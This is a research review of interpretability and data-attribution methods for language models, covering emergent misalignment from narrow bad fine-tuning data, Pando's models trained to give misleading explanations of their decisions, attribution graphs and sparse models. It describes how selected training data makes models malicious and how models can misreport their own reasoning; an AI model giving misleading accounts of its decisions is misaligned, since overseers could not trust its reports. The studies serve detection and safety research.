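Kowal and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or false medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four data sets, each half harmless and half bad. They then ranked the examples by their influence on a direction associated with malicious answers, removed some, and fine-tuned again.

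Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models less malicious. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could make them more malicious than training on the full data set. For insecure code, training on the full data set gave a malice score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected part gave roughly ten times that. On all four data sets, rankings based on the direction predicted these changes better than ordinary influence functions did.

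To find out what the influential examples had in common, Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They grouped the training examples by their active features. For one answer about violent revenge, the most influential groups concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Ordinary influence functions gave groups about legal terms and tax relief, which matched incidental words in the answer. Removing whole groups and fine-tuning again also worked better when the direction-based ranking was used to choose the groups. This links a readable property of the data to a tested change in behaviour, but it doesn't give a rule for when the model will answer maliciously.

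Kowal and colleagues also tried faster scores. The simplest, Vector Filter, measures how strongly a training example itself activates the direction in the model before fine-tuning. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method, but it doesn't estimate what removing an example would do. When the training data were mathematics problems with wrong solutions, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, which presumably don't look malicious.

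On a real collection of conversations with assistants, however, Vector Filter did best. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole collection raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. This suggests that similarity can be enough for choosing training data, but it doesn't make a single example's similarity score an estimate of its influence.

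### A linear rule and 200 training examples

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a readable rule to a language model and then estimated how individual training examples would change the rule. Their rule is linear, comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, rather than a decision tree.

The rule predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, will refuse a request. Its inputs are internal features from a sparse autoencoder. Out of 12,288 features, Habibi and colleagues kept 75 whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless requests, and another language model wrote a short label for each. They calculated the weights by ridge regression:

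W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

X has one row per request and one column per feature. Y lists the log probability that the model begins its answer to each request with "I can't". The number λ, here 5, keeps the weights small.

| Requests | Rule agrees with the model | Always guessing the more common outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
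| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

These figures measure fidelity on new requests, with a language model judging whether each answer was a refusal. They are low. On harmful requests, the rule mispredicts the model's behavior in almost a third of cases, so an example may affect the rule quite differently from the model. Habibi and colleagues accept this and describe the rule as a simple surrogate that shows tendencies.

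To trace the rule to data, they took 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they trained the model for a single step and measured the changes in the features, ΔX, and in the log-probabilities, ΔY. With U = XᵀX + λI, the weights change by approximately

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹ (ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU · W), where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX.

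Suppose a single feature has activity 1 on one request and 2 on another, the log-probabilities are −4 and −3, and λ is 5. Then U is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, XᵀY is −4 − 6 = −10, and the weight is −1. If a training step raises the second log-probability to −2, the weight rises by 2 × 1 / 10 = 0.2. If the step instead raises the second activity to 2.1, the weight rises by (−0.3 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.01. The formula separates a change in how the model represents a request from a change in how readily it refuses.

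This example also shows why the weights are hard to interpret. The request with more activity is more likely to get a refusal, yet the weight is negative. The regression has no constant term and log-probabilities are never positive, so the weights must be mostly negative to produce predictions near the threshold of about −28. Eight of the ten largest weights for harmful requests are negative. The missing constant could explain much of this pattern, though Habibi and colleagues interpret several of these negative weights as gaps in the model's safety behaviour.

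They have separate evidence of a gap for one feature, which responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. The model refused only 32% of the 50 requests that most activated this feature, compared with 42.9% overall. The training example that most shifted the feature's weight towards refusal was a refusal to list reasons why someone can't speak English.

Many examples also affected features that seem unrelated to their content. Learning to refuse a story about murdering a warthog shifted the weight for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would expect. But it also shifted the weight for requests about religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and the weight for copyright permissions away from it.

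Habibi and colleagues used such side effects to flag examples that might be doing harm. They fine-tuned one version of the model on all 200 examples, one on an automatically filtered set, and one on a set from which a person had removed flagged examples after reading them. They then tested each version on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Correct decisions | Harmful requests refused | Refusals that were justified |
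| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Automatic filter | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Filter with human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Training on the data filtered with human review gave nine more correct decisions out of 200 than training on the full set, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The automatic filter gave one more. The original model still made the most correct decisions, although it refused far fewer harmful requests. Each result comes from a single training run. There was no comparison with removing the same number of examples at random, and the filtered sets also had a different balance of refusals and helpful answers. If the filter removed mostly refusals, that alone might have made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, regardless of which refusals were removed. Habibi and colleagues say these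 controls are needed before the gain can be credited to their method.

The choice of features is another weak point. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained with different random starting values find different features in the same model. A second autoencoder could therefore lead to a different rule, traced to different training examples.

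### Language models built to be traced

Some researchers avoid the problem of low fidelity by making the readable parts a step in the model's own computation. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, did this with prototypes, as in ProtoTree, but without a tree. Their models, called PRISM, have an ordinary network up to the last step, where it produces a list of numbers z that determines the next token. PRISM approximates z by adding up a few prototypes pᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and keeps whatever is left over as a remainder r. If W is the matrix that turns z into a score for every token, then

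scores = W · r + Σ aᵢ · (W · pᵢ).

For the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little …", one prototype raised the score of "bit", as in "a little bit". Another raised "help" and "work", and a third raised "love" and "patience". The sum is exact, so a reader can see how much each prototype added to each candidate's score. In a small model trained on children's stories, the predictions depended mostly on the prototypes. Removing them increased the prediction loss by 8.08, while removing the remainder increased it by only 0.64. But the prototypes explain only the last step. The rest of the network determines which prototypes become active, and it is as hard to interpret as before.

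Training pulls each prototype towards the internal states that real text produces. A reader can look up the passages closest to a prototype, such as "The Riverwalk in San" for one that completes place names. These passages resemble the prototype, but it doesn't become a copy of any of them, as it would in ProtoTree.

Ley and colleagues also calculate influence scores, restricted to the weights of the prototypes. This was about 470 times faster than EK-FAC, and the two methods' top-ranked passages overlapped substantially. But EK-FAC is also an estimate, and Ley and colleagues leave a comparison with retraining to future work.

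Ley and colleagues tested the prototypes by suppressing some of them in a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They used keywords to find 86 prototypes, out of 16,384, that favoured sexual content, and suppressed these while the model wrote. The average score for such content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.668 to 0.154, with no measurable loss of quality. This shows that the prototypes affect what the model writes. Ley and colleagues also describe suppression as effectively removing the impact of the corresponding training data, but the test doesn't show this, because the same data also shaped the rest of the network. A model trained without them might differ in other ways.

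The largest of these designs is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues first built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "formal tone". The model learns to represent these concepts and computes the score of each possible token as the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder.

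An explanation can measure a concept's effect correctly even if the concept's name is inaccurate. Suppose the variable called "sports" also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, and changing it would have the predicted effect, but a reader would see "sports" and overlook the gender bias. An exact decomposition therefore doesn't guarantee that biases become visible.

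Steerling-8B looks for the origin of an output by retrieving the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to the output's. Madsen and colleagues write, "We do not claim training influence." Like the matches from OLMoTrace, the retrieved texts don't show which data led the model to produce the output.

### Attributing the tests of an extracted tree

None of these methods traces the individual tests of a tree extracted from a deep network to training data, although existing techniques suggest ways to try. RENTT stores the training examples that reach each node, which show where a test applies but don't explain why the network learned it. In the one-test tree for the X-rays, every film reaches the root, so the stored list would be the entire training set.

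Influence functions could provide better candidates if the tree comes directly from the network's weights. Suppose a first-layer unit computes 0.02 × age − 1, which gives the test "age over 50". If the influence calculation predicts that removing certain records would change the constant from −1 to −1.04, the predicted threshold is 52. An investigator could rank groups of records by how far removing them would move the threshold.

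A surrogate tree is harder to trace to the training data because its tests don't change smoothly. Most small changes to the network don't affect which test the tree-building program chooses, but some make it switch to another variable. The influence formula requires a slope, which here is zero or undefined. One alternative is to keep the test fixed and trace the difference between the network's average scores on the test's two sides, which changes smoothly with the network's weights.

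The candidates would still need a retraining test. Training and tree extraction both vary from run to run, so one pair of trees wouldn't be enough. For the X-rays, researchers could train ten networks on all 1,000 films, ten on the 200 left after removing the 800 behind the marker rule, and ten on random sets of 200 films, which are just as small but keep the link between marker and disease. They would then extract a tree from each network and count how many trees test for the marker. If most trees from the full and random sets did, but few from the 200 remaining films did, the likely cause would be the link between marker and disease rather than the number of films.

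## Do these explanations work for language models with billions of parameters?

So far, these explanations work only for small parts of such a model's behaviour. An exact tree for the whole model would be far too large to store. When researchers trained a model with over 2 billion parameters to follow small decision trees and then tried to recover the trees, most tools for looking inside the model didn't help. A tree can replace a language model on one narrow task, but it may do the task well without making the same decisions as the model. Researchers have applied the main alternative, a graph of internal features, to larger models, but it leaves part of the computation unexplained and usually covers one prompt at a time.

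### The size of an exact tree

Google's Gemma-2-2B, released in 2024, has about 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its 26 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, have 9,216 hidden units each, or 239,616 in total. A complete tree with one yes/no test per unit could have 2^239,616 leaves, a number with 72,132 digits.

RENTT builds only the branches that real examples reach. On Monke and colleagues' fits, a network with 10,000 hidden units needs 31 to 630 GB, and memory grows as the number of units to the power of 1.7 to 1.9. Gemma-2-2B has about 24 times as many units, which gives

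31 GB × 24^1.7 ≈ 7 TB at the low end, and 630 GB × 24^1.9 ≈ 260 TB at the high end.

Monke and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it goes far beyond the networks they converted. Even their figure for 10,000 units is an extrapolation.

The calculation also underestimates the difficulty. It covers only one token, but the feed-forward layers run again for every token. A text of 100 tokens would need about 24 million tests, and the same fits then give between 17,000 and 1.7 million terabytes. The calculation also leaves out attention. Finally, Gemma's feed-forward units aren't ReLUs. Each multiplies one weighted sum by a smooth function of another, so a tree could only approximate them.

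Nobody could read such a tree anyway. Gemma represents a token with 2,304 numbers, so each test would have 2,304 weights and a constant. One path through 239,616 tests would contain about 552 million numbers. A readable tree for a model of this size therefore has to be a surrogate that covers much less than the model's full behavior.

### Planting trees in a language model

Explanations of language models are hard to test because nobody knows the true rule behind most of the models' behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by training known rules into the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten properties: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. The other two scenarios concern choosing films and judging whether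 a request violates a policy.

For each model, Zhong and colleagues drew a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 2 might test whether the car is new and then whether it costs less than $50,000. Every path tests the same properties, but the order and the thresholds can differ between branches. The model learned the tree from 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings. They kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new cases.

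They also varied what the models learned to say about their decisions:

- **No explanation:** the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- **Faithful explanation:** it also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because the car is new and costs less than $50,000".
- **Misleading explanation:** it answered according to the true tree but gave a reason from another tree that used none of the same properties, such as colour and horsepower.

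With 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, there were 720 models in total.

The point of these conditions is that a tool for looking inside a model can't add anything if simply asking the model reveals the rule. Zhong and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Let D be a set of known questions and answers, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the output of an interpretability tool. Adding W raises the best achievable accuracy in predicting Y by at most

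√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the explanation determines the answer, I is 0 and so is the possible gain. For a gain of 5 percentage points, I has to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, which is very little information.

In the main experiment, the investigator was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received the answers to ten random inputs, plus the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The percentages below are the rule's fidelity to the fine-tuned model, each with a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points.

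| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
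| Nothing, but with a vote among matching trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The gradient method measures how much the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" changes when the numbers that represent each word change. RelP is a variant that modifies how the calculation passes through the network. When explanations were absent or misleading, these two methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve it. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful, but was slightly worse than providing no extra information when they were misleading.

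The last row makes the gain from looking inside the model seem smaller. It shows the results of a simple program that draws many random decision trees, keeps those that match the ten answers, and lets them vote. With misleading explanations, the program did almost as well as RelP without access to the model's activations. But it is told in advance that the rule is a tree, which someone investigating natural behaviour wouldn't know.

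All methods were less accurate on deeper trees. Without explanations, accuracy with RelP fell from 96.6% at depth 1 to 90.4% at depth 2, 70.9% at depth 3 and 60.8% at depth 4. With the ten answers alone, it fell from 94.4% to 57.2%. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and if all are equally likely, ten random inputs reach fewer than eight of them on average.

RelP was better at finding the relevant properties than at recovering the whole rule. For trees of depth 4, it raised the F1 score for naming the right properties from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose by only 3.6 points. These trees have only four properties but 15 tests, and knowing that price matters isn't enough to know the price at which the answer changes on each branch.

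### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues then examined the tools' outputs directly. For 80 of the car models, they calculated importance scores for the five properties with only two possible values, such as brand and colour. Suppose a tool gives brand a score of 8 and colour a score of 2 for every model. Its scores depend only on the property, so they don't help to find the rule. A useful tool would give brand a high score only in models whose tree tests the brand.

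The researchers measured how much of the variation in the scores came from each of three sources, added in this order: the identity of the property, its value (Toyota or BMW), and whether the tree uses the property.

| Method | Which property | Its value | Whether the tree uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
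| Autoencoder features, ranked by activity and rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of the model into predicted words, mostly detected which properties the prompt mentioned. Ranking autoencoder features by gradient did not have this problem, but it hardly detected the rule either. In another test with all ten properties, RelP and gradient scores ranked a property used in the tree higher than an unused one at least 79% of the time. Scores from autoencoder features did so about half the time, which is no better than chance.

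The set-up may have put some tools at a disadvantage. The fine-tuning changed only weights in the attention layers, and circuit tracing does not explain attention patterns. The autoencoders came from a public collection trained before these models existed, so they may have had no feature for a rule the model learned later. The tools might do better on rules a model learned during its original training.

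Better processing of the same information did not help much. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 variants over about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The best beat RelP by 0.8 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error, and the agent found no new kind of useful signal.

### From planted rules to natural behaviour

Pando shows that a model with billions of parameters can follow a small decision tree closely, and that the tree can still be hard to recover from a few of the model's answers. It doesn't show that such models normally make decisions this way. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their fine-tuned models contain an explicit tree. Training rewarded the right answers, which a model can compute without one.

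They argue that the negative results still matter because natural behaviour should be harder to explain than the planted rules. This seems mostly right. The planted rules use at most four properties, all named in the prompt. The tone of a reply to an angry customer may depend on properties that nobody has thought to list, and there may be no small tree that predicts it well.

In another respect, Pando is harder than real investigations. An auditor can often run a model on thousands of inputs and choose them carefully, as Trepan does, whereas Pando's investigator got ten random ones. RelP's advantage was about 10 points with three answers and shrank with more answers. Looking inside the model is therefore most useful when queries are scarce. The ten-input limit also rules out the algorithm in Boix-Adserà's theorem, which needs activations for many inputs.

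### A tree that takes over one task

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) builds a tree from the decisions of GPT-6 Luna, a commercial language model, on one narrow task. In a simulated warehouse, a robot sometimes gets stuck behind obstacles that are missing from its map. Every two seconds, the language model reads a report of about forty entries and decides whether the robot should plan a new route, wait, turn, resume its route, call a person or just continue.

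The tree condenses each report into 13 variables, such as how long the robot has been standing still and what is blocking its route. When no rule fits a situation, the program queries the language model and stores the answer as a short rule. If a later answer contradicts the rule, the program adds a test on the first variable that differs between the two situations. It relies on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in at least two separate runs.

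After 200 practice layouts and fewer than 100 calls to the language model, the tree had about 30 rules. Ceder and colleagues then tested it without the language model on 20 new layouts. The robot succeeded on a layout if it reached its goal, or called a person when there was no way through.

| Supervisor | Layouts that ended correctly | Decisions covered by a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 18 of 20 | – |
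| Language model alone | 16.3 of 20 | – |
| Tree | 18.3 of 20 | 99% |

Coverage was high, but Ceder and colleagues do not report how often the tree and the language model made the same decision in the same situation. The success rates imply only that both succeeded or both failed on about 73 to 90% of layouts. Even on those layouts, they may have made different decisions.

The method also changes the tree on purpose when the language model's advice is poor. The program replays each run without a particular intervention to see whether it was necessary. In all three training runs, it removed the rule of waiting for moving pedestrians after ten such waits had proved unnecessary or harmful. These corrections help the robot's owner but make the tree a less faithful description of the language model.

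Another reason the tree's tests reveal little about the language model is that nearly all their thresholds come from the instructions the researchers wrote for the model. For example, the instructions define a robot as stuck after four seconds. If the model actually treated a robot as stuck after three, the tree could not show this.

Fidelity could be measured by comparing the tree's answers to new reports with the language model's. This would be cheap, because all the calls in a training run cost less than two US cents. Fidelity should be calculated separately for each action, since the language model probably answers "continue" most of the time. The method ordered about three interventions per practice layout, and the language model alone made about 25 decisions per test layout. If these rates are typical, a tree that always answered "continue" would have a fidelity of nearly 90%.

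Researchers have measured fidelity on other narrow tasks, but the trees for gendered pronouns came from much smaller models. The linear refusal rule in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model and often mispredicted its behavior.

### Trees written by a language model

People also use language models to write decision trees for data in tables. This is different from explaining the language model, though the two are easy to confuse. In *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives the column names and a description of the task, such as predicting diabetes. It proposes tests like "age ≥ 20" and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. A program arranges the tests into a tree using a few labelled examples. The language model then reviews each path and can change the label at the leaf.

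Qiu and colleagues describe this as distilling the language model's knowledge, but they judge the tree by how well it predicts the data. Accurate predictions show that the proposed tests suit the patients, but the language model may not apply those tests when someone asks it for a diagnosis. When Qiu and colleagues hid the column names, the language model's own predictions became much less accurate, so it evidently uses what it learned about terms like "blood pressure". The tree doesn't show how it uses this knowledge. A rule that the language model writes on request is no better an account of the model than the explanations in Pando, which could be wrong even when stated confidently.

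### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace how internal features combine to produce a model's next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed them at Anthropic and applied them to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method works as follows:

1. Train an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers from a large set of features, few of them active at once. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and all later ones.
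2. Run the model on a prompt and record the active features, the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's, add an error node that makes up the difference.
3. Hold the attention patterns and divisors fixed. The strength of a link is then the activity of the earlier feature times the weight that connects it to the later one, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming links.
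4. Remove the nodes and links that have little influence on the output.
5. Check the important links by changing features in the original model.

Step 3 resembles the exact conversion of a ReLU network, because fixing the parts that switch or multiply leaves only weighted sums. This avoids the problem that attention poses for trees, but only for one prompt, because a different prompt produces different attention patterns. The graph shows what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why.

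In one example, the model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph links the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour the letters D, A and G, and links those features to others that favour "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

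| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

These errors add up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model with transcoder features and left out the error nodes, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that were easy for the original model, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text.

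With error nodes, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but nothing explains the error nodes themselves. In one published graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt. The other 39% came from error nodes.

Removing nodes makes the graph easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues compared several cut-offs for one acronym prompt. The completeness score is the share of important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for.

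| Nodes kept | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers also switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and in the simplified model behind the graph, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably after several layers. A single link in a graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain of links.

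Ameisen and colleagues say that training the transcoder takes significant compute up front, although each model needs only one. It takes this much because the transcoder can be far larger than the model. For a model with the dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, each feature would have 2,304 input weights and an average of 13.5 × 2,304 output weights. Ten million features would have about 334 billion weights, over 100 times as many as the model. Alternatives that take less compute use a separate transcoder for each layer, or the model's own neurons, but usually give less readable graphs.

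The method also requires access to the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose weights are public. Researchers from EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features.

### Why a graph can be smaller than a tree

A graph can compute an intermediate result once and use it in many places, while a tree has to repeat it on every branch that uses it. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and favour answers that end in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and together these features lead to 95.

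The features for 6 and 9 also work for 16 + 29 and 46 + 9. A tree that tested the tens digits first would need separate tests for 6 and 9 below each of the 100 pairs of tens digits. If it also tested every pair of last digits, it would have 100 × 100 = 10,000 leaves. Two separate tables, one for the tens digits and one for the last digits, need only 200 entries in total, plus a step that combines their results. The decision diagram for parity saves space in the same way, by letting branches merge.

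Real graphs are more complicated. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features played a prominent role in two-digit addition. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to map the links between features for all prompts at once, but many of these links were hard to interpret until the researchers restricted the map to features active in addition problems.

A graph with 55 nodes explains a single prompt, so it should be compared with one path through a tree, not with a whole tree that covers thousands of inputs. Its 55 nodes are still far easier to inspect than the 239,616 tests on one path of an exact tree for Gemma-2-2B.

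### Automatic descriptions

Someone still has to work out what the nodes in a graph represent. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and repeated some of the analyses on a model with 32 billion. Its graphs use the model's own neurons, so they need no transcoder.

For each important neuron, ADAG measures how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely next token. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model writes descriptions of each group. Another language model predicts the group's profile from each description alone, and ADAG scores the description by the correlation between the predicted and true values.

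Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's automatic descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand. Both sets of descriptions scored about 0.78 for which words activate the groups. For the groups' effects on the next token, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. However, ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts for each description, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes only one.

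In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", with 93.4%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit a two-step calculation, from city to state and then from state to capital.

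The labels were less reliable in a study of a prompt that led the model to give unsafe medication advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as expected. But switching off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, the opposite of what the label suggests. ADAG scores a description by how well it predicts a group's profile, which evidently doesn't always show how the group affects a whole answer.

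ADAG also has some of the same gaps as attribution graphs. It doesn't explain attention patterns, and it leaves out neurons that contribute less than a threshold, which is 0.5% of the output score by default.

### Models with fewer connections

Another option is to train a language model that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only a circuit's few units from the full model severely impaired performance on the task, which showed that the model depended on them.

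*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can understand the individual roles of a substantial share of the weights that remain in sparse models, a far larger share than in dense models. But the dense model it uses for comparison from outside the study, Pythia-70m, has only 70 million parameters, so the result is not evidence about models with billions.

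Setting most weights to zero reduces what a model of a given size can do. It also produces a new model instead of explaining an existing one. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. The training rewards combinations of sparse and dense layers that still predict text well. Showing that the two models compute their answers in the same way would require changing a circuit in the sparse model, carrying the change across the bridges, and checking that the dense model's behaviour changes as expected.
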